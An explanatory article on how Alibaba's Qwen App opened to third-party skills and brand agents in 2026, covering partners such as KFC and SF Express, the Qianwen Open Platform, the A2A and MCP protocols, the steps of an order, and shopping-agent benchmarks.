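# Third-party agents and skills in Alibaba's Qwen App

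## The Qwen App and the June 2026 announcement

The Qwen App (千问, also written Qianwen) is the consumer AI assistant of Alibaba, the Chinese group that owns the Taobao online marketplace and a large cloud computing business. People type or talk to it on a phone, PC or web browser. Alibaba released a free beta version in China in November 2025. In the company's launch statement, Gabbie Fu described an assistant "that not only chats but gets things done".

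On 3 June 2026 Alibaba said it would let other companies offer services inside the app. A company could supply a skill, which is a single capability such as ordering for pickup, or run an agent under its own brand. The first partners were the fast-food chain KFC, the coffee chain Luckin Coffee, the ice cream and tea chain Mixue, and China Eastern Airlines. Some of what Alibaba described already worked, some was in testing and some was only planned, but press coverage often did not distinguish between these.

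### The app and the models

The app runs on a family of language models also called Qwen. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, translate and answer questions. By itself, it only produces text. The Qwen App puts such a model behind a chat window and adds accounts, payment and links to shops and services.

Alibaba can change the model while the app stays the same. The app started on Qwen3. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* announced that the company would build Qwen3.6-Plus into both the Qwen App and Wukong, a separate platform for businesses. By early August 2026, the app supported the newer Qwen3.8-Max, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026).

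Because the app and the model share a name, several reporters confused them in June. 钟 (2026) wrote in *阿里千问全面开放第三方 Agent 和 Skill，肯德基、瑞幸等首批接入* that Alibaba had opened its large language model to third parties. Yicai Global (2026) described developers running agents "on the AI model platform". In August, China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens Qwen to AI agent developers* (2026) and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Opens Qwen Platform to Outside Developers* (2026) made the same mistake, reporting an open platform for the "AI model Qwen".

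Alibaba's English statement of 3 June, by Ivy Ke, said the Qwen App was opening "its ecosystem to third-party agents and skills". Reuters also described Qwen that day as a consumer app. The announcement concerned the app, and developers did not need it to access the models. In February, Alibaba Cloud had introduced Qwen3-Coder-Next as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Alibaba did the same with the much larger Qwen3.8-Max.

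A company that uses a Qwen model still has to build a product and find users, whereas one that joins the Qwen App gets access to the assistant's existing users and can bring software it developed elsewhere. The courier SF Express based its agent in the app on AI Xiaofeng (AI小丰), an assistant it had already built for its mini program (a small app that runs inside a larger one). Luckin developed its assistant with Volcano Engine, the cloud business of Alibaba's rival ByteDance.

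### Agents, skills and the main assistant

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, using other programs and stored information. 中华网's *顺丰成为首批入驻千问快递企业，“AI对话式服务”生态布局持续扩容* (2026) describes an everyday example from SF Express. A customer opens the SF Express agent and writes that they need to send a document to Shanghai. The agent helps fill in the address, checks whether SF accepts the item, estimates the price and delivery time, and guides the customer through placing an order. The customer can change or cancel the order in the same conversation. Because SF runs this agent under its own name, it is a brand agent.

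A skill does less than an agent. KFC's skill lets a customer order food for collection without opening a KFC conversation. The customer asks for a nearby KFC meal in the general Qwen conversation, which is the main assistant, and the software behind it calls the skill. The main assistant answers the egg question from the model alone, but uses a skill when a request needs a shop's menu, prices or ordering system.

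People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. 钟 presents skills as parts of an agent, so a KFC agent would have skills for ordering, store-finding and coupons. That is a reasonable design, but KFC connected a skill directly to the main assistant and had no agent open to the public. Alibaba's managers use "agent" for the company's own connected services, including maps and shopping, which have no outside brand involved.

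### Alibaba's own services came first

Alibaba spent about six months connecting the app to its own businesses before inviting in other companies. In its November 2025 launch statement, it had promised maps, food delivery, travel booking, office tools, shopping, education and health guidance.

The largest step came on 15 January 2026, when Alibaba connected five services to the Qwen App at once. TMTPost's *Alibaba’s Qwen App Launches AI Shopping With Full Ecosystem Integration* lists them as Taobao for shopping, Taobao Flash Sale for deliveries within about an hour, the travel agency Fliggy, the map service Amap, and Alipay for payment. Alibaba opened the test to all users and said it had added more than 400 features. In February it ran a Lunar New Year campaign with 3 billion yuan ($431 million) in incentives. It also planned to add its grocery chain Freshippo, and it added ride-hailing.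 Reuters dates a connection between Qwen and Taobao to May, but TMTPost had already reported one in January, so the May step was presumably a deepening of the existing link.

These services gave Alibaba practice while it controlled both the assistant and the businesses it used. If the assistant misread a taxi request, the problem stayed within the group, which also ran the taxi booking. When the assistant works with an outside company, that company controls the menu, stock and membership scheme.

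Alibaba announced the Qwen App's first external partnership, with China Eastern, on 23 April in *Qwen App Expands Seamless End-to-End Agentic Experience with First External Partnership* (2026). Passengers could search for flights, buy tickets, choose seats and check in within one chat, using requests as loose as "pick a spacious seat with a good view". Alibaba still planned to add links to the airline's loyalty scheme and trips that combined flights with hotels and cars. The June announcement added a general invitation to companies in any industry and a promise that they could run their own agents.

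### What Alibaba announced on 3 June

At the time of the announcement, companies could already connect skills, and several had. Later they would also be able to run brand agents, with each company setting its agent's persona and range of services. 东方财富网's *阿里千问向第三方Agent开放，肯德基、瑞幸首批接入* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report carried by the finance portal Eastmoney, adds that Alibaba planned to launch a platform for connecting agents and skills soon, so no such platform was yet open to companies in general.

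Alibaba said the future agents would keep a long-term memory of each customer and offer proactive service, such as unprompted travel reminders or warnings that loyalty points were about to expire. Fan Zhang, who leads the effort to bring partners into the app, said the aim was to share with other companies what Alibaba had learned about interpreting requests and matching them to services.

KFC's skill covered more than 13,000 restaurants in China and let customers order, pay and arrange pickup. In Alibaba's example, a user asks for a two-person meal under 60 yuan at the nearest branch. The technology site 快科技 reported the next day, in *肯德基Skill正式接入千问* (2026), that the app could also apply KFC's membership card and any coupons that matched the order. The Southern Metropolis Daily listed KFC among the companies still testing an agent, which was separate from the skill.

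It is less clear whether Luckin's service was already available. Alibaba's English statement describes only a future agent, which might warn a customer of long queues at noon and suggest ordering an hour early. The Southern Metropolis Daily, however, reported that customers could already place Luckin pickup orders through a skill. Jessie Wu of the news site TechNode also listed Luckin among the companies with a working skill. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Opens Qwen AI to Third-Party Services in Push for Agent Dominance* (2026) reported that pickup orders already worked and named Luckin as one of the partners. The three reports probably draw on the same company briefing, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. Alibaba's statement does not contradict them. However, Alibaba describes KFC as the first restaurant brand to go live, which is true only if Luckin came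 later or if a coffee chain does not count as a restaurant.

China Eastern was offering its services through a skill, continuing the April partnership, while it tested an agent. Alibaba said the agent would be able to build itineraries from what it had stored about a passenger's plans and preferences.

Mixue was only testing the new feature. Alibaba named it among the first companies to do so, and neither Wu nor the Southern Metropolis Daily included it among those with a working skill. Readers could easily have missed this in the Reuters report, which listed Mixue with KFC and Luckin as brands whose agents people would be able to buy from.

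### Which agents have launched since

Brand agents from outside companies became publicly available on 10 August 2026, when Alibaba opened the Qianwen Open Platform, which lets companies and developers connect to the app, PCs and AI glasses. In *千问开放平台上线 顺丰、自如、盈米基金、天鹅到家等首批接入*, 徐 (2026) explained that each agent has its own conversation space, which a user opens with an @ mention or from an icon at the top right of the screen. The partners in that report include SF Express, the home-rental company Ziroom, the fund adviser Yingmi, Hello's car rental service, the appliance maker Midea, a weather service and a bus service, but none of the four June partners.

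The absence of KFC and Luckin from 徐's list suggests that their agents were not ready on 10 August, though the list is incomplete. ITBear's *我把千问当生活助手用了一周，这几个Agent很有用* (2026) describes a tester's week of early access, during which the tester tried an agent from the housing platform Beike that 徐 does not mention. 徐 could have left out an agent from KFC or Luckin in the same way. That seems unlikely, because both are household names in China, and a company announcing its first partners would normally put them ahead of a bus service.

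Luckin is the hardest case to settle. The company showed an agent named AI Lucky at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. 第一财经's *亮相WAIC2026！瑞幸咖啡以全链路数智化实践重构咖啡产业未来* (2026) describes AI Lucky as fully connected to Qwen, WeChat and Alipay. 每日新闻摘录's *瑞幸打造AI Lucky智能体 亮相2026世界人工智能大会* (2026) adds that customers can choose, adjust and pay for a drink by voice. Both accounts read like company publicity, and neither explains what "connected" means inside the Qwen App. AI Lucky might have its own conversation space there, or it might be the software behind the pickup skill that customers had been using since June.

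The evidence about Mixue is weak. *小县城的蜜雪冰城，什么时候能用上AI点单功能呀？* (智能生活手册, 2026) dates the chain's formal entry to July 2026, as a skill for pickup orders, and mentions a summer offer of iced lemonade for one yuan. The article appeared on 5 December with a notice that an AI system had generated it from public information. Even if it is accurate, it describes a skill rather than a brand agent.

No report of a public brand agent from KFC or China Eastern has turned up, and the June skills are still the only known services from either company. As of 5 December 2026, none of the four companies that Alibaba named first, except possibly Luckin, is confirmed to have launched a brand agent in the Qwen App.

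Alibaba and ByteDance each announced that they would close the feature that let ordinary users make their own agents, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). Existing user-made agents stopped working on 15 July, the same day that new Chinese rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect. The closure did not end the plan for company-run agents, which opened to the public less than four weeks later.

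### Timeline

Alibaba also brought agents beyond the app. In July, it introduced "agent glasses", an update that gives its AI glasses access to third-party skills and agents (Alibaba, 2026). Zhang (2026) reported that in September the company launched Qwen Intelligence, which helps phone manufacturers build agents into their devices.

| Date | Event | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Alibaba releases the Qwen App in beta | Chat, research reports, slides, coding help |
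| 15 January 2026 | Alibaba connects Taobao, Alipay, Taobao Flash Sale, Fliggy and Amap | Shopping, delivery and travel from Alibaba's own businesses |
| 23 April 2026 | China Eastern becomes the first outside partner | Flight search, tickets, seats and check-in |
| 3 June 2026 | Alibaba announces third-party skills and brand agents | KFC and Luckin pickup, China Eastern services; brand agents in testing |
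| 15 July 2026 | Alibaba closes user-made agents | Old settings and chat histories, for a transition period |
| 17 July 2026 | Luckin shows AI Lucky in Shanghai | A Luckin service in the app, in a form that reports leave unclear |
| Early August 2026 | Alibaba adds an agent marketplace to the app | A place to browse agents |
| 10 August 2026 | Alibaba opens the Qianwen Open Platform | Brand agents from SF Express, Ziroom, Yingmi and others |
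| 22 September 2026 | Alibaba launches Qwen Intelligence | A product for phone makers, not a new service in the app |
| 5 December 2026 | An AI-written article describes Mixue ordering | Mixue pickup through a skill, if the article is right |

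## How a company connects a skill or an agent

A company that joins the Qwen App through a skill has less control over the conversation than one that runs a brand agent. A company can also use both, as KFC and China Eastern planned to in June.

### The two routes compared

If a customer asks for a KFC lunch in the general Qwen conversation, the main assistant works out what the customer wants and calls KFC's skill, which returns data such as nearby branches, dishes and prices. KFC decides what is on sale and what it costs, but Alibaba's assistant writes the answer. The exchange stays in the main conversation, so the assistant can take account of something the customer mentioned earlier, such as a train to catch at one o'clock.

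KFC can change its menu, its prices and the function behind the skill. Alibaba can change everything else, including the model. A new model may describe the same menu differently or call the skill in different situations, and KFC would have no say in either change.

A company's own software writes its brand agent's replies, and the company sets the agent's persona and scope, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen app opens its ecosystem to third party agents*. A rental company could give its agent a brisk manner and have it decline questions unrelated to housing. The company could also rewrite those instructions later without waiting for Alibaba to update the main assistant.

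The launch reports do not explain which company keeps the record of a customer's conversation with a brand agent. The customer types into Alibaba's app and the brand's software answers, so the messages presumably pass through both companies' systems. Alibaba still controls the app, the user's Qwen account and the places where people find agents. It can close a whole category of agents, as it did in July with user-made agents.

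A skill should be less work for a company that has an ordering system but no conversational software. An agent makes more sense when a service involves many steps over a long period. For example, 徐 suggests that partners might later build a "rental calendar", in which a housing company's agent would follow a tenant through cleaning, repairs, lease renewal and moving. No partner had launched one as of August.

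### Joining the Qianwen Open Platform

Most public information about how the Qianwen Open Platform works comes from a single text. The news site DoNews published 杨亮's (2026) *阿里千问开放平台上线，用户可在千问上租房租车、寄快递* on 10 August, the morning the platform opened. 徐's report appeared less than two hours later and matches it almost word for word. Both probably copied a company release, so they are good evidence of what Alibaba promised but not of how well the platform works.

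**Registration.** A company would first need a developer account and some proof of identity, but the launch reports do not describe this step. They say only that the platform is open to "ecosystem partners and developers". Alibaba had promised in June to give all companies access, but it is unclear whether a single café can now join on the same terms as SF Express.

A company can **connect an agent it has already built** if the agent communicates through a standard protocol (an agreed format for messages between programs). The reports do not name the protocol. They list several of the first partners under the name of an assistant, such as Lenovo's Lexiang and Yingmi's Qieman Xiaogu, so these companies may have reused agents they already had.

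**Authorize.** 徐 and 杨亮 both mention "one-click authorization" without explaining who authorizes whom. The phrase appears in a sentence about moving an agent onto the platform quickly, which suggests that the company gives Qwen permission to reach its agent. In at least some cases, users must give permission too. The fund adviser Yingmi's agent can check a customer's investments for duplicate funds or too much money in one place, but only after the customer authorizes access to the account. Online services commonly handle this by sending the customer to a login page and then issuing a token, a temporary digital key that opens only the data the customer agreed to share. Alibaba has not been reported to use this method.

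The platform lets developers test the whole path from the customer's message to the company's agent and back. This can catch problems that appear only when the app and the agent work together. For example, KFC's agent might return a correct price in a format that the Qwen App cannot display, or the app might drop the customer's location before the request reaches KFC. It is unclear from the reports whether Alibaba checks the test results or leaves that to the company.

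Once a company publishes an agent, users can open it with an @ mention. The agent presumably also appears in the agent marketplace that TechNode reported three days before the platform opened.

The launch coverage does not mention any accuracy check before an agent is published, grounds for removal, joining fee or commission on orders. Alibaba may have given these terms to developers without publicizing them. The coverage also does not mention stricter admission rules for financial services. Yingmi's agent suggests funds to people with spare money to invest for three years or longer, and a bad answer could cost a customer far more than a wrongly ordered coffee. Both 徐 and 杨亮 use the phrase "low threshold", but they are referring to the technical work of connecting an agent, not to the price.

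It is also unclear whether a company can use the platform to add a skill to the phone app. KFC added one before the platform opened. The August reports describe only agents with their own conversation spaces for the phone app, and discuss skills only for AI glasses, although the plan that the Southern Metropolis Daily reported in June covered both agents and skills.

### What Qwen supplies

A company that brings an agent still needs a way to recognize customers, take their money and show them what they have bought. Qwen supplies four things for this:

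- **Accounts.** The customer is already signed in to the Qwen App. A company with its own membership scheme would still have to match that person to a member before it could apply points or coupons.
- **Payment.** The agent can use Qwen's AI payment service, so the company does not have to build its own checkout for the app.
- **Order integration.** The company can connect its orders to Qwen. 徐 does not explain how far this goes, but the obvious use is to let customers find an order again after the conversation has moved on.
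- **Interface components and templates.** These are ready-made parts for the screen. A food company might use them to show a menu with pictures and buttons, which is easier to choose from than a paragraph listing twelve burgers.

The platform also supports multimodal interaction, which means that people and agents can exchange more than text, for example speech or images.

These parts save work but also tie the agent to the Qwen App. A company could move its agent's instructions and knowledge of the menu to another assistant fairly easily, but it would have to rebuild whatever depended on Qwen's accounts, payment and templates.

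### The first partners

Alibaba said its first partners covered more than ten sectors. 徐 and 杨亮 both list the same twelve outside services, which fit into about seven broad groups.

| Sector | Outside services named on 10 August |
|---|---|
| Parcels and couriers | SF Express; Shansong (闪送), for urgent local deliveries; Kuaidi100 (快递100), for parcel tracking |
| Housing | Ziroom, for home rentals |
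| Home services | Swan Daojia (天鹅到家), for cleaners and other domestic help |
| Investment | Yingmi, through its agent Qieman Xiaogu (且慢小顾) |
| Travel and transport | Hello, for car rental; VariFlight (飞常准), for flight information; Dudu Bus (嘟嘟巴士) |
| Weather | Caiyun Weather (彩云天气) |
| Electronics and appliances | Lenovo, through its assistant Lexiang (联想乐享); Midea, through its smart-home service Meiju (美的美居) |

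Alibaba either counted sectors more finely than this or included partners it did not name. The second is likely, since the published list ends with "and others".

Alibaba connected some of its own products at the same time. Its logistics company Cainiao arranges parcel deliveries, and two products from its Quark brand organize stored files and scan documents. Users can therefore send a parcel from the app through Cainiao or through an outside company, SF Express or Shansong.

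Many of these services answer questions or handle bookings that take several steps. The August list has no food and drink services, which dominated the June announcement. This fits the difference between the routes, since a skill is usually enough for someone who wants a coffee, while looking for a flat takes more discussion.

### Skills for AI glasses

The platform has a separate arrangement for Alibaba's AI glasses, which have a camera and respond to speech. According to 徐, this arrangement is open to all developers and industry partners and has two modes. One lets a developer add a skill, and the other lets a partner customize the glasses for a particular industry, though 徐 gives no example of the latter.

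A developer can create a glasses skill by describing it in ordinary language. 徐's example is "What's around me" (身边有什么), a skill for people with impaired vision. It uses the glasses' camera to warn them about obstacles ahead, such as a step or a raised threshold.

KFC's skill depends on the company's menu and ordering system, whereas "What's around me" combines a camera with a model's ability to interpret pictures, so one person could write it without owning a business. Its failures are also more serious, because someone could be injured if it doesn't detect a step. The example includes no figures on how often it detects steps correctly.

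### MCP and A2A

Alibaba has not publicly named the standard protocol behind the platform, but two widely used protocols illustrate the idea. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects one agent to another.

Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) 协议使用入门*, a tutorial for programmers, explains why both MCP and A2A exist. In its example, a personal shopping assistant buys food from two other agents, one selling burgers and one selling pizza. Google recommends MCP for tools, which receive a request and return a result. It recommends A2A for agents because placing an order can take some discussion, and a seller's agent can ask the assistant questions.

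KFC could offer its ordering system through MCP by running a server with tools to find restaurants, read a menu and price an order. This example is hypothetical, as no source identifies the protocol behind KFC's actual skill. Each tool would have a name, a short description and a list of the inputs it needs. The software behind the assistant would show these details to the model.

When a customer asks for a two-person meal under 60 yuan, the model selects the restaurant tool and fills in the customer's location. The software sends that call to KFC's server, which returns data on the nearest branches. The process repeats with the menu tool, and then the model writes a reply. KFC's server sends nothing directly to the customer, so this matches the skill route.

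A2A is closer to the brand agent route, because it connects one agent to another. Alibaba Cloud's *Third-party agent integration* requires developers to follow version 0.2.5 of the protocol when they connect an outside agent to a different product, a suite for building assistants that can work with speech and images. The Qwen App may use the same version, another version or something other than A2A.

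#### The agent card

An A2A connection starts with an agent card, a small file that describes what an agent does and how to reach it. Baidu's *A2A接口文档*, the documentation for a rival Chinese platform, compares the card to a digital business card. Other software reads the card to decide whether the agent suits a task, how to phrase a request and how to connect securely.

In Alibaba Cloud's suite, the developer enters the card's web address in a control panel. The sample card belongs to an invented "Super AI Assistant" that can repeat what the user says, add two numbers and teach basketball. A card for an imaginary KFC agent would need the same kinds of information:

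| Part of the card | Entry for the imaginary KFC agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | KFC Pickup Assistant; helps customers order meals for collection | Identifies the agent and what it does |
| Address | A secure web address on KFC's server | Shows where to send requests |
| Versions | Agent version 1.0; protocol version 0.2.5 | Lets the other side check that the formats match |
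| Capabilities | Can stream replies | Allows an answer to arrive in pieces |
| Security | Requires a key | Keeps out callers that KFC has not approved |
| Input and output | Plain text | Limits what the two sides can exchange |
| Skills | Order a meal; find a branch; check coupons | Describes the requests the agent can handle |

On an A2A card, "skill" instead means an entry describing something an agent can do. Every card in Alibaba Cloud's suite must have at least one. 钟 used the word in a similar sense in June.

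#### The request and the streamed reply

Once the suite has the card, it can send the agent a message. For the KFC customer, the message would contain the text "a two-person meal under 60 yuan at the nearest branch", a label marking it as the user's, and a message ID. The suite wraps this in a request with a separate ID, so it can match the reply to the request. It can also attach a context ID, which links the message to earlier ones. Without a link like this, KFC's agent might fail to connect "make it spicy" to the meal the customer asked for.

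The suite then either waits for a complete answer or keeps the connection open and receives the answer in pieces, which lets the customer start reading sooner.

A streamed reply from KFC would begin with a notice that the agent had received the task. The text would then arrive in pieces, such as "The branch on Nanjing Road has a two-person set" followed by "for 55 yuan." Each piece carries an instruction either to add it to the earlier text or to replace that text, and the last piece is marked as the end of the answer. A final notice marks the task as completed.

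If the agent needs more information, such as whether the customer wants chicken or beef, it sets the task's status to "input-required", and the suite passes the customer's next message to the same agent. If the agent turns the task down, it sets the status to "rejected", and the suite handles the request itself. A third status, "failed", is for errors. Because the status determines whether the agent or the suite responds to the customer next, a badly designed agent could hold on to a conversation after the customer had moved on to something else.

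Alibaba Cloud offers a second arrangement that gives the outside agent more control. Alibaba Cloud's *百炼及三方Agent直连调用* explains that a developer can switch off the suite's own text model and send every user request straight to the outside agent. The suite still tries to identify what the user wants, but its greeting, instructions, stored knowledge and long-term memory stop working. This resembles a brand agent with its own conversation space, because the company controls the replies but also has to supply whatever the general assistant would have remembered.

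#### What a shared protocol leaves to the developer

A common format reduces the work of joining several assistants but does not eliminate it. Baidu's platform can publish a company's application as an A2A service, but it uses version 0.2.6, while Alibaba Cloud specifies 0.2.5. Baidu also requires a security key before it releases the agent card, while Alibaba Cloud's suite sends a key in a differently named field when it calls the agent. A developer who wanted to connect a Baidu-built agent to Alibaba Cloud's suite would have to check both the version and the key handling.

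The text limit is a larger obstacle, because Alibaba Cloud's suite accepts only plain text from an outside agent, even though the suite itself handles speech and images. An agent could describe a menu but could not send a picture of one. The Qianwen Open Platform is supposed to offer visual templates and payment and order integration, so it must use something beyond the basic text exchange in this example. A company that already had an A2A agent might therefore get a conversation working quickly and spend most of its time on the ordering screens.

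### The similarly named site for model access

Alibaba also runs a developer site called 千问云开放平台. Its name differs from the Qianwen Open Platform's (千问开放平台) by one character, 云, meaning "cloud". On the cloud site, a developer gets a key, sends text or images to a model and pays for the use. The site's documentation covers Qwen models and models from other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. LiteLLM's *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)*, a guide to software that connects programs to many model providers, calls the service Qianwen AI Platform in mainland China and QwenCloud internationally.

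The two sites are easy to confuse because the cloud site also has agents and skills. Its eight "QianWen AI Skills" are add-ons for a developer's own agents, covering tasks such as generating images and checking usage. To create an agent there, a developer specifies a name, a model, a set of instructions and rules about which tools the agent may use without permission. The sample agent is a data analyst that works with spreadsheet files and must ask before running commands on a computer. The developer can call the new agent from other software, but creating it does not make it available to Qwen App users.

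A company could use both sites. Ziroom, for instance, could pay for a model on the cloud site, build a rental agent with it, and then bring that agent into the app through the Qianwen Open Platform. Ziroom could learn from the cloud site's prices what the model costs to run, but not whether or how much Alibaba charges for a place in the app. The cloud site's documentation includes a guide to MCP, which shows that developers can use the protocol with Alibaba's models but doesn't establish which protocol the app accepts.

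## How a request becomes an order

Alibaba's example of a two-person KFC meal under 60 yuan only outlines how an order works. Ke and 快科技 list what the app does, but neither explains how the software does it or mentions the customer approving the order.

### The 60-yuan meal, step by step

| Step | What Alibaba describes | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The app parses it | The model picks out the brand, the number of people, the spending limit and the location |
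| Find the store | The app selects the closest one and shows how far away it is | It compares the phone's location with KFC's list of branches |
| Choose the food | The app matches a set meal to the customer | It gets that branch's menu and looks for enough food for two within the limit |
| Estimate the pickup time | The app shows a time | The figure comes from KFC and reflects how busy the branch is |
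| Apply discounts | Membership benefits and coupons apply automatically | KFC's system checks which ones the customer holds and whether they can be combined |
| Confirm | Nothing | The customer sees the branch, the food and the total before paying |
| Pay | The customer pays in the app | The payment service tells KFC that it has the money |
| Collect | The customer picks up the food | KFC issues a number or code to show at the counter |

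The request leaves out details a cashier might ask about, such as when the customer will arrive and whether either person avoids spicy food. The assistant can ask, which slows the order, or guess and let the customer correct it.

"Nearest" can also be ambiguous. In Ke's second example, a customer says they are 20 minutes from the train station and wants a chicken burger "nearby", which could mean near the customer or near the station. If the customer is on the way to catch a train, a branch at the station makes more sense, and the burger should be ready in about 20 minutes.

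Discounts complicate the 60-yuan limit. Ke places them at checkout, presumably after the app has chosen the food, but the customer probably cares more about the final price than the menu price. In an invented example, KFC sells a two-person set for 70 yuan, and the customer has a coupon for 10 yuan off and a membership card that takes off 10%. The coupon alone brings the price to exactly 60 yuan, which is not under 60, and the card alone brings it to 63. With both, the set costs 54 yuan if KFC applies the coupon first, or 53 if it applies the card first. The set qualifies only if KFC lets customers combine the two. An app that ruled out every item with a menu price above 60 yuan before checking discounts would never offer it.

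Pickup times can vary widely on a busy day. *星巴克被打到瑞幸价* (陈, 2026) describes an office worker who tried two tea shops at half past one on 7 August 2026, when Chinese tea shops were promoting the "first milk tea of autumn". One was taking orders only for the next day, and the other offered pickup at half past three. Most of the tea shops that 陈 checked had fewer than 30 orders waiting, but some had queues of several hundred cups. At those branches, an estimate based on the shop's usual waiting time would have been far too short.

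Customers can check a takeaway order in Qwen before they place it. Shanghai Open University and Shanghai's educational television station teach this in a video course for people aged 55 to 75. 上观新闻's *《AI通识100分》（长者版）㉚* (2026) describes an episode in which viewers learn to tell Qwen their dietary requirements, let it narrow down the options, and check the order before confirming it. Customers can probably check KFC pickup orders in a similar way, although the course does not cover them.

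After payment, the kitchen can start cooking and a mistake becomes harder to undo. 钟 lists a pickup reminder among KFC's functions, so the app may tell the customer when to collect the food.

### Ways into a service

A KFC customer asks the main assistant, but users can also reach a brand agent by typing @ and its name or by using a menu. Each method gives the system different information.

When a user **asks the main assistant**, it receives the request and whatever the user said earlier in that conversation. It then has to work out which outside service, if any, the request needs. This is easy when the user names KFC. When a user says only "I want to order a milk tea", Qwen suggests drinks from nearby shops, and the user picks one and describes how they like it, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026). When that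 report came out in March, outside brands could not yet connect their own ordering skills. Now that they can, the main assistant would still have to choose which brands to show.

Users can choose a company by typing @ and its name, so the system does not have to infer which one they want. If the user adds a request in the same message, the company's agent can start on it immediately. For example, "@SF Express, send this document to Shanghai" identifies the courier, the item and the destination.

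Opening an agent from the menu shows which service interests the user but not what they want from it. They may only be browsing. The agent needs a first message before it can do anything useful, unless it has stored information about the user.

杨亮 describes the agents' conversation spaces as separate but does not say whether an agent can see what the user told the main assistant. If it cannot, someone who mentioned a nut allergy in the main conversation would have to repeat it after opening a restaurant's agent.

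Some information about the user can be available to the system however the user enters. The Qwen account identifies the user, and Michigan Public reports that Qwen already has the location of people who use Alipay and can work out where to send a delivery. A shared account does not guarantee that every agent receives this information.

### Hands-on tests

In August 2026 the publication Tingchao TI tried several services in the Qwen App. The SF Express agent handled a parcel smoothly. The agent for Taobao's instant-delivery service did less well because it did not have access to the writer's past orders. However, the main assistant reordered the right coffee when the writer asked for their usual.

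This is surprising, because Alibaba owns both the assistant and the delivery service. It suggests that the main assistant and the delivery agent had access to different data. Alibaba had connected the main assistant to Taobao's instant-delivery service and Alipay in January (Alibaba, 2026), so the assistant may have been able to look up earlier purchases there. It may also have remembered the coffee from a previous conversation. The delivery agent, working in its own space, may have had neither source. Or it may have had permission to see the orders but failed to look them up.

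This was one reviewer's test, and Alibaba may have changed the agent since. If the difference is real, a user would do better to ask the main assistant, rather than the dedicated delivery agent, for a repeat order. But an outside brand's agent could handle repeat orders better than the main assistant. KFC, for example, can keep a record of what a member bought at the counter or in its own app, while Qwen might have records only of orders placed through Qwen.

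No hands-on test of a KFC order or of Luckin's pickup skill in the Qwen App was found. The closest substitute is 懒人's *我花7万token点了杯咖啡*, which tests one of the tools Luckin released on 9 June for people to order through their own AI software. 懒人 used the command-line tool, which is controlled by typed commands, with a cheap model from Moonshot AI.

懒人 first asked about the 诺布 branch, but the tool could not find it because the full name was 诺布中心 ("Nuobu Centre"). It suggested supplying the latitude and longitude, which few people ordering a coffee would know. 懒人 then asked for nearby branches and got a list that showed a shop 10 km away as 0.29 km away.

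With the right branch, the order went through quickly. 懒人 asked for an orange americano, and the tool returned an order number, the item, the price and a code for paying with WeChat. It did not prompt 懒人 to choose pickup or delivery, or to customize the drink. The order was for pickup, with the same beans, no added sugar and no sparkling water, as 懒人 had ordered it before. These settings were right, but a customer who wanted delivery would have had to notice the mistake before paying.

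The tool charged 13.90 yuan for a large cup, although 懒人 had previously paid 12.90 yuan for an extra-large one in Luckin's mini program. Luckin's coupons change often, so this does not prove that the tool missed a discount. In a second test, with an assistant called WorkBuddy, 懒人 found the same prices as in the mini program for both pickup and delivery.

These results show that a company's ordering system can accept an order even when the search for a shop goes wrong. They do not measure how well Luckin works inside the Qwen App, which uses a different model and may get the customer's location differently.

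### Benchmarks of shopping and service tasks

Small failure rates at each step add up over a whole order. According to KrASIA's *Why ride-hailing is harder for AI than generating text or images*, which discusses Qwen's taxi service, a booking can involve more than ten connected steps, and overall success can then fall below 60%. If each of ten steps independently works 95% of the time, the whole booking succeeds just under 60% of the time. With four steps, the figure is about 81%.

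The closest benchmark to the KFC example is *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao et al., 2026), from JD.com, a competitor of Alibaba. It tested 11 models on 291 shopping tasks, 90 of them for takeaway food or other quick deliveries. Each task called for several items that worked together, such as dishes and drinks for a group. The model also got a budget and five or six coupons, some of which could not be used together.

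To make sure that every task was possible, the researchers first had a model put together a workable basket, and then wrote the request, coupons and budget around it. The tested models never saw that basket and could pass with a different one. They had to meet four conditions:

- The items had to satisfy every requirement in the request.
- The coupons had to give the lowest possible price for that basket, and the final price had to fit the budget.
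- The reply had to explain the purchase clearly.
- The prices and totals in the reply had to be correct.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, met each condition in 84% to 92% of the tasks but met all four in only 61.2%. It had thinking enabled, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. Without thinking, it met all four conditions in 14.4% of the tasks and found the best coupons for its basket in only 39.2%.

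Thinking did not help every model. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small Qwen model, scored 12.4% without it and 5.2% with it. Li and colleagues found that with thinking on, the model used its calculator an average of 1.19 times instead of 4.21 and made more arithmetic errors. The score is a poor indication of how well the Qwen App performs, because the app supports the much larger Qwen3.8-Max.

The KFC order should also be easier than most of these tasks. It involves one restaurant and a few requirements, whereas the takeaway and quick-delivery tasks averaged between nine and ten criteria. Ke's description of the checkout suggests that KFC's own system calculates the discounts. If so, the model does not have to work out the coupons, which an ordinary program can do reliably.

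Requests that combine several services are harder to complete. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) tested models in a simulation of food delivery, restaurants and travel with 66 tools. The researchers at Meituan, which runs one of China's largest delivery services, based the tasks on real customer requests. A second model played the customer and gave the customer's requirements gradually, so the tested model had to ask questions. The best model completed 48.3% of tasks within one type of service but only 30.0% of those that combined types. The team attributed 61.8% of the failures to reasoning, 21.1% to tool use and 7.9% to handling the conversation. The tests used 2025 models, including GPT-5, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

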